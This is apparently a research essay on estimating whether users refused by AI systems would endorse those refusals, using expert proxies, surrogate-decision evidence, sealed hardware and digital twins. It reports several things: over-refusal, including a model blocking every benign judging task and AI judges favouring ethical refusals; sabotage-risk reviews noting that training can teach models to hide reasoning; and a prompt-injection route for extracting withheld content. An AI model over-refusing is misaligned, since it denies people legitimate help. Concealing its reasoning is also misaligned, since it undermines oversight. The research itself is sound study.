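Endorsement might even fall as the danger grows, because a more dangerous answer is often more useful to the person who asked. Owen loses little if a system won't explain a menu, but he would feel he had lost a lot if it withheld a working method of tracking his partner. An outsider has no use for the method and would probably support the refusal more as the danger increased. Mild cases could therefore understate how much outsiders endorse refusals in dangerous cases and overstate how much users like Owen do.

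Researchers can match the stakes of the real case more closely by using an answer that was once dangerous but no longer is. Suppose the system declined to explain a tracking method that relied on a software fault, and the manufacturer has since fixed the fault on every phone. Owen could read the whole answer and judge the refusal by the danger at the time. An expert would first have to confirm that the old method wouldn't help someone find one that still works. Such cases are rare, and Owen may find it hard to take a method seriously when it no longer works.

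Another option is to use a fictional danger. In a role play, the player could ask how to misuse a tracking device that doesn't exist, then read complete instructions that work only in the story. Unlike any of the answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, this one would be harmful, though only within the story. The player would know exactly what the refusal had withheld, but would have to imagine both the temptation to use it and the person it would hurt.

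### Harmless stand-ins in biology

Someone might object that scientists often learn about dangerous things by studying harmless ones. A biologist can practise a procedure on a harmless microbe instead of its deadly relative. Similarly, to find out whether an AI system could help beginners with dangerous laboratory work, researchers can give beginners tasks that use safe materials and compare those who have the system's help with those who don't.

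Such a trial replaces the deadly microbe with a safer one but keeps the procedure. This is reasonable because the researchers want to know whether people can carry out the procedure, and many laboratory techniques take much the same skill whichever microbe is used. But the researchers still have to assume that the two cases match. The deadly microbe may be harder to grow, and a beginner may work differently when a spill could kill them.

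A study of refused users measures their opinion of withholding something dangerous. If researchers swap the dangerous answer for a harmless one, they remove the danger, which is the main thing participants are supposed to judge. A laboratory trial would have the same problem if it asked beginners who had spent a week with a harmless microbe whether an AI system should help people grow a deadly one.

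Laboratory trials could still help indirectly by showing how much difference an AI system's answers make. If beginners with the system's help completed no more of the safe tasks than beginners with a search engine, researchers could include that result in a summary of a withheld answer. A user who had assumed the answer would have worked might then change their mind about the refusal.

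## Having experts read the answer for the user

A laboratory trial can suggest how much an AI system's answers tend to help, but somebody has to read a particular answer to learn what it contained. Ruth can't safely read the fasting plan, but a doctor can read it for her as a proxy reader. How much this reveals about whether Ruth would endorse the refusal depends on what the researchers ask the doctor to judge.

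### Choosing the readers and the question

The researchers need people who may lawfully read the answer and are unlikely to misuse it. Any doctor could read Ruth's plan. For the tracking instructions, the researchers might choose a security engineer who already knows many such methods and would gain little from another. Possessing some material is a crime, so they may be unable to form a panel for it. Otherwise, a small panel is much safer than full disclosure. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the answer, a panel of three has about a 3% chance of at least one leak, compared with 87% for a study of 200 users.

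With Ruth's permission, the researchers tell the readers what she asked for, why she wanted it, what she already knew about fasting and what has happened since. Her current opinion of the refusal is probably the best single predictor of what she would say after reading the plan, but readers who know it may copy it. The readers could predict her answer once before they learn her opinion and again afterwards.

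The readers work separately, and the researchers can ask them either of two questions:

- How dangerous and how useful is this answer?
- What would Ruth say about the refusal if she read this answer?

An expert's rating of the withheld answer can differ greatly from the user's view of the refusal. The doctor sees that the plan's advice on eating again could cause a medical emergency, so she rates the plan as very dangerous and not very useful. Ruth might read the same plan, accept everything the doctor says about it, and still object to the refusal because the website she used instead was worse. If the plan were cautious and the doctor considered it harmless, Ruth might still endorse the refusal because it made her stop and think.

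Only the question about Ruth's reaction estimates endorsement. Suppose 100 users asked for the same plan, and 60 would endorse the refusal after reading the plan. A doctor would give a single danger rating, because there is only one text. If the researchers treat "very dangerous" as meaning that the refusal was right, they will report 100% endorsement, a substitution error of 40 percentage points. The danger rating is still useful because Ruth can't judge the medical advice herself, but it describes the plan, not her opinion of the refusal.

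### How well people predict each other's choices

The best evidence on predicting another person's judgement comes from hospitals. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen.

An unconscious patient can't tell researchers whether a surrogate correctly judged what the patient would want. Researchers therefore ask people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately ask their surrogates to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* gives an example in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine.

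*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found similar accuracy. It covered 34 articles, 26 of which dealt with how well surrogates knew the patient's wishes. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies reported between 64% and 75%. Some of those studies date from before 2006, so the two reviews probably share some studies.

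An accuracy of around 70% may be better or worse than it sounds, depending on how varied the patients' choices are. A study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows why. These figures, calculated from its counts, cover three of its four imagined decisions:

| Decision after a stroke | Patients who said yes | Surrogates who predicted yes | Correct predictions |
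|---|---|---|---|
| Take a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96% |
| Have a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug | 9.5% | 5.5% | 87% |
| Join a standard randomised trial instead of taking the drug | 21.5% | 13.5% | 74% |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time about the drug, but someone who knew none of the patients and predicted "yes" for all of them would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to allow for this:

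κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the drug, expected chance agreement is about 95.1%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In the fourth scenario, which offered a different kind of trial, kappa was −0.02. A panel that predicts refused users' verdicts should report kappa too, because if most users endorse refusals, readers who always predict endorsement can look accurate.

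The stroke figures are more encouraging about overall rates. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would decline the drug, but the overall share they predicted was exactly right. Their predicted shares were 4 points too low for the procedure and 8 points too low for the trial. A panel might likewise estimate the endorsement rate fairly well while being wrong about many individual users.

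But those surrogates probably knew that nearly everyone wants treatment for a stroke. Nobody knows how many refused users would endorse a refusal after reading the answer. Suppose a fraction p of users would endorse it, and the readers are right about a fraction a of those users and the same fraction of the others. The rate they report is then:

pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If readers are right 68% of the time, a true endorsement rate of 60% would appear as 54%, and a true rate of 90% would appear as 64%. Even unbiased readers would therefore make the most popular refusals look much more controversial than they are.

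### Which way the errors go

Surrogates also make systematic errors. Several of the studies that Clayton and colleagues review found that surrogates underestimated how much patients valued things like not being a burden and having a say in who helps with their care. If proxy readers similarly underestimate how much Ruth minds having the decision taken from her, they will overstate endorsement.

Errors about treatment can go in either direction. In one study in the same review, when families had done little planning, Black surrogates tended to predict too little treatment and White surrogates too much. So researchers can't assume that one panel's errors will go in the same direction as another's.

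Surrogates make errors partly because they often consider what is good for the patient instead of what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about software that predicts patients' wishes. Five said they wouldn't use it because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A doctor who thinks the fast is a terrible idea may also answer "What is good for Ruth?" instead of "What would Ruth say?"

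Clear instructions seem to help. A systematic review cited in the life-story study found that relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to choose as the patient would. Proxy readers could write down their own opinion of the refusal, then their prediction of Ruth's verdict, to help keep their own disapproval out of the prediction.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking to the patient helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from earlier discussions, but five of the articles in the later review found that planning or talking together improved accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A conversation with Ruth could therefore make a reader more confident without making the prediction more accurate, so researchers shouldn't give confident readers extra weight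 until they have checked how accurate those readers are.

### Why a doctor may do worse than a sister

Most surrogates in this research were relatives or people the patient had chosen. A doctor who has never met Ruth knows more about fasting than her sister does, but much less about how Ruth reacts to being told what she can't do.

There is some evidence that professionals misread patients. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a controlled trial that found substantial differences between patients' wishes about life-sustaining treatment and clinicians' beliefs about those wishes. In another study it describes, the care orders in patients' medical records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 68% for surrogates, because records can be wrong for reasons other than a bad prediction. It is plausible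 but unproven that experts would be worse than relatives at predicting endorsement.

Experts may also see more danger than users would. An emergency doctor meets the people whose fasts went wrong and rarely hears from the others. Experts' own attitudes to risk may matter too. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates couldn't entirely put their own wishes aside, and that a wrong prediction might reflect a difference in risk preferences more than a misunderstanding of the other person's wishes. A cautious doctor might know that Ruth takes risks and still underestimate how many.

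The doctor has known most of the plan for decades, so she is also a poor judge of how new it would be to Ruth. Rather than rely on the doctor's impression, the researchers can give her the list of facts about fasting that Ruth wrote down beforehand and ask her to mark everything in the plan that isn't on it.

Relatives are rarely a practical alternative to experts. Asking Ruth's sister to read the plan would reveal that Ruth had asked for it, and the person who knows Owen best may be the partner he wanted to track.

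### The board that changed its advice on bird flu

In late 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu, which the researchers had modified to spread through the air between ferrets. The board thought the methods could help someone who wanted to do harm repeat the experiments, according to a statement from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2012). It advised the journals to publish the conclusions without those details. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this advice unprecedented. Only selected scientists would have received the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

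The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions of the two papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Yoshihiro Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Ron Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The board's members could judge how detailed the methods were and what someone might do with them. Flu researchers who wanted those methods, and a public that might face a pandemic, had to trust the board's opinion of papers they couldn't read. The board was also weighing risks and benefits, not predicting what a scientist who had been denied the methods would say after reading them.

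Before the experts changed their minds, the authors had revised both papers and, as CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports, given the board additional data. Kawaoka told Scientific American that he thought the members had also come to better understand the work's importance for public health (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The expert readers in a study of refused users therefore need the context as well as the answer. If the doctor doesn't know which websites Ruth would have turned to, she can't tell whether the plan was worse than the alternatives.

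The split vote shows that a small panel can misrepresent a larger one. Three of those 18 members picked at random would have had about a 25% chance of containing a majority against publishing Fouchier's paper. When readers disagree this much, researchers should report the split and not just the majority view.

### Lawyers who can barely consult the person they serve

In some British immigration and national-security cases, the government relies on evidence that it won't show to the person concerned. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads the evidence and argues for that person in the closed part of the hearing. The advocate can talk to the person freely before seeing the secret material, but generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them afterwards.

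A special advocate can judge whether the evidence supports the government's claims and whether the government is withholding more of it than necessary. But suppose the secret file puts a man at a meeting in a café on a certain Tuesday. He may have been in hospital that day, and the advocate can't easily ask him where he was without revealing what is in the file. He has to trust the advocate to notice details whose importance only he knows. A court-approved summary would help him only if it mentioned the café.

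A proxy reader's questions can also reveal the withheld answer. After reading the tracking instructions, the engineer may want to ask whether Owen has his partner's passcode, because the method would be useless to him without it. But asking would reveal to Owen that the method needs a passcode. The researchers can avoid this by giving every user a long questionnaire before anyone reads the answer, including many questions that will turn out not to matter. This is less of a problem with Ruth's plan, since asking whether she takes diabetes medicine reveals very little.

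### A reviewer who checked the black boxes

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) examined whether the company's AI models might sabotage people's work. It concluded that the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic, which makes Claude, redacted some passages and let METR, an organisation that tests AI models, read the report with and without the redactions.

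METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers what kind of material Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the removed text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the cuts were fairly small, that the public version marked all of them, and that the reasons (preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets) were justified on balance. It also recommended summarising some hidden information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added some detail to the final version.

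METR learned more by asking questions than it could have by reading alone. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The public still had to take a good deal on trust. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power training used, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

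Later reviews show that much depends on the terms of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers checked five redactions, suggested a fuller label for one, and thought Anthropic could have published part of another. They did not assess whether the company was right to leave out other information it had shared privately. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't. In a pilot with several companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participants could withdraw without an announcement. If AI companies can withdraw from a study of refused users in the same way, the refusals that remain may be the ones that make them look best.

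An independent reader could check Owen's redacted preview as METR checked Anthropic's report. The engineer could confirm that the preview marks every cut and that each label describes the text it replaces. He would have more trouble judging whether the hidden text matters. METR asked whether the redactions affected its own conclusions, but Owen may care about something the engineer considers trivial.

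### Three kinds of panel

Researchers can use experts alone, pair them with people who once made similar requests, or let an expert answer the user's questions.

| | Experts alone | Experts with former requesters | Expert who answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the verdict | The experts predict it | Each pair predicts it | The user |
| Main strength | Judging whether the answer was correct and dangerous | Knowing what it is like to want such an answer | Covering what this particular user cares about |
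| Main weakness | They don't know the user | Those who volunteer may be unusual | The expert's wording can sway the user |
| Main risk of a leak | A few vetted readers | More readers, some of whom may be tempted | The user pieces the answer together from the replies |

Experts alone are the easiest to recruit, and they could predict more accurately if they heard from the users directly. In one of the studies that Clayton and colleagues review, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who didn't. The doctor could listen to a recording of Ruth explaining why she wanted to fast and what she thinks of being refused.

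Alternatively, the researchers could pair the doctor with a woman who once planned a long fast. The doctor explains what the plan got right and wrong, and each writes down a prediction before they discuss it, so that the doctor's authority doesn't decide the result. Volunteers may mostly be people who regret what they asked for, so the researchers should also look for people who fasted and were glad they did. If reading the plan might tempt the woman, the doctor can give her the detailed summary instead. In Owen's case, a panelist who once tracked a partner should never see the instructions.

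Having the doctor answer questions is the most promising of the three for Ruth. She could ask, "Would it have told me when to stop?" and the doctor could reply, "Yes, but it left out some of the most serious signs." Ruth then gives the verdict herself, knowing more about what matters to her. This also makes up for the main weakness of a summary, whose author has to guess what she wants to know.

It is much riskier with Owen. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of about a million, so he could identify the method without the engineer ever naming it. Declining to answer can also reveal the method. If the engineer refuses to say whether it needs a passcode only when it does need one, Owen will soon work that out. The engineer therefore has to choose which questions to decline without considering the true answers, and should decline every question about the method. The engineer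 could still say how specific the instructions were and whether they mentioned the law.

The expert's tone can sway users just as a summary's can, and it may also change from one conversation to the next. Written replies would help because another reader could check them against the withheld answer before the user sees them.

### Expert approval and the user's own judgement

Three doctors might read the plan and all agree that the AI system was right to refuse. But Ruth could object that no one asked for their opinion, and their approval can't replace her endorsement.

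The doctors' reading can still inform Ruth's judgement. People rely on experts for facts they can't check themselves, and Ruth's verdict would be just as much her own if a doctor told her about the mistake in the plan. According to Shemmer's test for advice from a better-informed self, it can be enough that someone the person reasonably trusts could see why the advice is justified. A doctor who has read the plan could be that trusted person for Ruth.

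However, judging whether the refusal was right takes more than medical expertise. The doctor knows better than Ruth how likely the plan was to injure her, but has no special authority on how much risk she should be free to take. If Ruth hears the doctor's overall verdict, she may simply defer to it.

The researchers can measure how much the doctor's approval sways users by giving all of them the doctor's findings and telling a randomly chosen half that the doctor also approves of the refusal. If 55% of those who receive only the findings endorse the refusal, compared with 75% of the others, the doctor's approval accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points, since both groups learned the same things about the plan. The 55% would be the better estimate of endorsement, because those users had to weigh the danger for themselves.

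## Having an AI model read the answer for the user

An AI model can read Ruth's fasting plan and keep nothing once someone deletes the session, whereas a doctor who reads it will remember it. The model can also read thousands of withheld answers in the time a panel needs for a few.

Researchers could use a model in two ways. An inspecting model reads the withheld answer and reports a verdict, and the system then erases the text so that the answer doesn't leak. A digital twin imitates a particular user, so Ruth's twin is meant to predict accurately what Ruth would say about the refusal. A study could combine them by showing the withheld answer to Ruth's twin and then erasing the session, but preventing leaks is no evidence that the twin predicts Ruth's opinion accurately, or vice versa.

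### A market where buyers forget what they don't buy

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested whether AI agents could get around Arrow's paradox by forgetting. They built a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. It worked like this:

1. A person gives a buyer agent a question and a budget.
2. The buyer agent posts a request for information.
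3. Seller agents search their papers and reply with offers. Each offer contains the passage itself and a price.
4. The buyer agent ranks the offers, and a language model reads the best three and decides which to buy.
5. The system erases the passages that the agent rejected. The person gets only what the agent bought.

To test whether reading the passages helped, the researchers offered models a choice of three passages. One was the "gold passage", which was sure to contain a good answer because Llama 2, one of the three models tested, had used it to write the question. The models saw either the full text or only the titles of the paper and section. The table gives the change in percentage points when they could read the full text.

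| What the model bought | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +17.24 | +18.34 | +4.79 |
| The gold passage and others | +1.38 | −13.06 | +3.83 |
| Only other passages | −14.75 | −6.65 | −3.45 |
| Nothing | −6.90 | +3.63 | −6.71 |

All three models chose better when they could read before buying. Llama 2's large gain is partly misleading, though, because it came mostly from no longer buying other passages along with the gold one. If you count every purchase that included the gold passage, the increase is about 19 points for GPT-4, 9 for GPT-3.5 and only 5 for Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the results support the idea of inspection but are weak evidence of how well a current model would do it.

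A study of refused users would need a stricter rule than this market does. In the market, a person receives a passage if the buyer agent approves it, but Ruth must never receive the plan, whatever the model concludes. The system would have to erase the text every time and release only the model's verdict.

The model's task would also be harder than judging whether a passage answers a question, which depends mostly on the passage. The model would have to predict whether Ruth herself would endorse the refusal.

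### Proving that the model forgot

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, use game theory to work out what people could gain from a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories. In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays first and then checks the list. If it doesn't want the names, its officers take the pill and the spy returns the money. The spy can safely show the whole list because a buyer who backs out forgets it. This works only if the spy can be sure that the officers took the pill.

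A language model doesn't retain a text after the session ends, since reading it doesn't change the model. It's much harder to prove that whoever runs the computer didn't keep a copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look inside. The hardware can issue a certificate, called an attestation, that shows which program is running. An outside body could then confirm that the program deletes Owen's tracking instructions and releases only a verdict.

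*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to inventors who are afraid to show their work to investors. Each side sends an AI agent into the sealed environment. If the agents agree on a price, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money. Otherwise, the environment deletes the session.

Sealed hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret between several hardware providers, k of whom would have to conspire to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and C is the penalty, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than:

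kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

For example, with a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, two providers can protect a secret worth up to $6 million, and three can protect one worth up to $21 million.

This calculation is reassuring for Owen's instructions, because no hardware company would risk $1 million to get them. It is much less reassuring for instructions for making a weapon, because the formula holds only if thieves want money and fear the penalty, and someone who wants to kill people may not care about either. Schlegel and Sun also cite attacks that reveal what a sealed program is doing through its timing or memory use. Probably nobody should generate the most dangerous answers, even in sealed hardware.

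With this hardware, researchers studying less dangerous answers would never have a file of them to guard, as they would with most other substitutes. One model could write the fasting plan inside the sealed environment and another could read it there.

The drawback is that nobody could check the models' work. Bottazzi and Park (2026) note in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that no outsider could see the replies in a real sealed environment to score them. They used ordinary computers to study how AI agents respond to evidence that they are in such an environment. Ten models played an inventor's agent. When a security check failed, all ten revealed less about the invention. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had when merely told the environment was secure, but three revealed less.

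Researchers studying refusals should test their inspecting model on safe answers they can read themselves before running it on dangerous ones in a sealed environment. They may also find that a model won't write the withheld answer even when it has good evidence that no person will see the answer.

### How much a verdict gives away

If the model reads the fasting plan and reports only "right", meaning the system was right to refuse, Ruth learns almost nothing about the plan. The model may have judged it dangerous, useless, or merely the kind of thing an AI system shouldn't write. If she then endorses the refusal, she may only be deferring to the model, as she might to a doctor. If the researchers skip Ruth and count the model's verdict as hers, they are measuring the model's judgment instead of hers.

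Ruth would learn more if the model filled in a short form, rating from 1 to 4 how specific, new, correct and dangerous the plan was. She could then reach her own verdict.

The newness rating could be especially useful to Owen because a summary can't safely provide it. He could list every method he knew, and the model could report whether the instructions contained one he hadn't listed.

Owen could use this to find the method, just as he could by questioning the engineer. If he lists a thousand candidates and the model reports nothing new, about ten more questions will narrow them down to one. In general, n questions with m possible replies each can distinguish up to mⁿ possibilities. A form with four ratings from 1 to 4 has 256 possible results, so two different forms about the same answer could distinguish up to 65,536 possibilities.

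Erasing the session makes this problem worse, because it leaves the model with no record that Owen has already asked nine related questions. Something outside the session has to count them. Schlegel and Sun discuss "one-time programs", which run once and then destroy their secrets. A study could use one to give each user a single report on questions the researchers chose in advance. The limit should apply to each withheld answer as well as to each user, because otherwise ten people who made the same request could pool their reports.

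The model should also choose its replies from a fixed list. A free-text comment could accidentally reveal the method, and Owen could hide an instruction in his own list telling the model to describe it.

Counting possible replies measures how much information gets out, but not what someone could do with it. Owen might keep searching for another month just because he learned that the instructions would have worked, which is only a yes-or-no fact.

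### How well digital twins match real people

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses that answers new questions as that person would. To make Ruth's twin, researchers would give a language model her answers to a long survey and tell it to reply as she would. They could then show the twin the fasting plan, which can't hurt it, and ask whether the refusal was right.

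Many tests of this idea use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. In the first results, the digital twins were about 72% accurate on questions they hadn't seen, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article, and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did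 the same.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% sounds good until you see that random answers score 63% and that a model knowing nothing about the person scores 73%. The correlation of 0.20 is the more informative figure, and it's low. Twins based on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. (An earlier study of twins based on interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by knowing which answers are popular with everyone.)

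The twins were also not very accurate about averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error you would expect from asking ten real people. A study using twins of 2,000 refused users might therefore estimate the endorsement rate no more accurately than interviews with ten of those users.

Twins can still reproduce differences between groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data to re-examine 12 experiments, each comparing two groups who saw different versions of a question. In one, which tested how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the difference between versions was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between their answers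 and their twins' was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

If digital twins of refused users behaved like this, they might correctly predict that adding a doctor's warning to a summary raises endorsement, but still be useless for identifying which users endorse the refusal.

The survey may not have covered the right topics, so Wang and colleagues tried a task where a person's party should matter a great deal. They gave six models information about each person, including their party, and tested how well the models could predict how Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side rates them. The best model, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22. This is higher than in most of the earlier experiments, but still far too weak for the model to stand in for an individual.

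More recently, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. Adding the posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did best for people with middling scores. For people with extreme scores, the models often gave answers that scored close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other.

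The test used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may do better. The result still matters for refused users, because collecting Ruth's past chats would be much easier than having her complete a survey that took the original participants almost two and a half hours. Someone who plans a ten-day fast is also probably unusual in some way that affects her verdict, and a twin whose answers tend towards the average would not reflect that.

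Peng and colleagues found two further tendencies that could inflate endorsement. Twins seemed more likely than people to give socially desirable answers, and their answers were more favorable to technology, including algorithms that help with hiring. Ruth's twin might therefore agree too readily that extreme fasting is unwise and that it is acceptable for an AI system to decide such things.

### Models that approve of refusals

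Developers train most widely used models to refuse dangerous requests, so either kind of AI reader, unlike a doctor, may approve of refusals because of that training.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong AI models used as judges agreed with human preferences between chatbot replies over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But a model that agrees with people at a high rate overall can still consistently disagree with them about one kind of reply.

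In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI judges rated ethical refusals, which cite harm or values, significantly more favourably than human users did. He calls this difference "moderation bias". He found no such gap for technical refusals, which cite a limit such as a lack of current data, so the judges weren't simply more forgiving of unhelpful replies.

The bias could affect most of the cases in a study of refused users, since most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected gave an ethical or legal reason. Reward models, which score replies during training, also differ from users. Zheng and colleagues found that these models undervalue partial compliance, which users liked second best, after a full answer. This doesn't show that the models prefer outright refusals.

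Pasch compared ratings of replies, so the comparison can't show how much an AI reader would overstate endorsement. But the direction of the bias is worrying because it would make an unpopular refusal look acceptable, and the company that issued the refusal would have little reason to complain. Random mistakes by readers would instead make a popular refusal look more controversial than it is.

Using the model that refused Ruth would be the worst choice, because it would probably apply the same standard again. A model from another company would be better, but its developer may have trained it in much the same way. A model without any safety training might have the opposite bias and flag no problems with the plan.

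Researchers can test for the bias by changing only the reason given for a refusal. They could show the model the same request and withheld answer in two versions, one saying that the system declined because of possible harm and the other that it lacked information. Suppose citing harm raises the model's predicted endorsement by 25 percentage points, but raises real users' endorsement by only 5 when they see the same two versions of a harmless case. The 20-point difference would suggest that the safety wording inflates the model's predictions. If so, the researchers could hide the refusal message from the model and tell it only that the system didn't answer.

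An AI reader may also refuse to read the answer. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt et al., 2026), a study of how strictly chatbots moderate their replies, used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku as judges. According to a summary by Lantern, the researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds, even though judging the replies didn't involve producing anything harmful. If a reader blocks only the most dangerous answers, a study of refused users will lose the refusals that users may be most likely to endorse. Researchers should count the blocked answers and report them separately.

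### Checking the reader with harmless answers

Researchers can test how well an AI reader predicts users' endorsement by using only refusals where the withheld answer turned out to be harmless, such as the plan for giving up sugar. That way, no one has to see dangerous text.

The model reads each withheld answer, along with whatever the user has shared about themselves, and predicts whether that user will say the refusal was right for them. The researchers store the predictions before any user sees an answer. Each user then reads the full answer and gives their verdict.

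Suppose 200 users take part:

| | Model predicted endorsement | Model predicted rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User endorsed the refusal | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| User rejected the refusal | 64 | 56 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model would be a poor guide to the overall endorsement rate and an even worse one to individual users' verdicts. It predicted that 60% of the 200 users would endorse the refusal, but only 40% did. Its predictions were right for 112 users (56%), while predicting that every user would reject the refusal would have been right for 60%. The correlation between its predictions and the users' verdicts is 0.17, and kappa is 0.15.

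The researchers should run the same test with a model given only each user's age, sex and similar facts, and with one given no information about the user. If Ruth's twin does no better than these models, her long survey didn't help. The researchers should also use unpublished cases. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong preference for default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in the model's training data.

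A model that fails this test shouldn't be trusted with dangerous answers, but passing isn't enough to justify that trust. A model could accurately predict that people will object to a refusal about sugar and still approve almost any refusal that mentions a risk of death.

Wang and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their study of political parties. Using answers from 500 people, they cut GPT-5.4's average error from about 26 points to 4. When they applied the correction to a second group, they couldn't check its accuracy because nobody in that group had answered the same questions. Refused users who can't safely read their withheld answers are in the same position as that second group. Answers that were once dangerous but no longer are, such as a tracking method that relied on a since-fixed fault, would be a harder test than the sugar plan, because the model would have to predict verdicts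 on a refusal made for a serious reason.

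## Correcting the results with answers that are safe to show

Testing an AI reader on harmless answers shows how often it gets users' verdicts wrong. Researchers can test a summary or any other substitute the same way, then use the errors to correct the results for answers they can't show. How well this works depends on how similar the refusals that withheld harmless answers are to those that withheld answers researchers can't show.

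### Which answers researchers can show

Mistaken refusals are probably the largest source of answers that are safe to show. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked 10 commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. Most people could safely read such criticism, but someone living under one of the restrictive governments might get into trouble for having it on their phone. Researchers therefore have to consider the reader as well as the text when deciding whether an answer is safe to show.

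It can be hard to tell from the request alone whether a refusal was mistaken. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of how often models refuse harmless requests, found that AI judges could label a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal as toxic just because it contained the word "illegal". So it had Mistral-7B, a small model without moderation, answer the prompts, and then checked whether the answers were harmful. But a small model might give a harmless answer to a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge to give a harmful one. A study of refused users therefore needs an answer as good as the one the user would have received, and an expert to check it.

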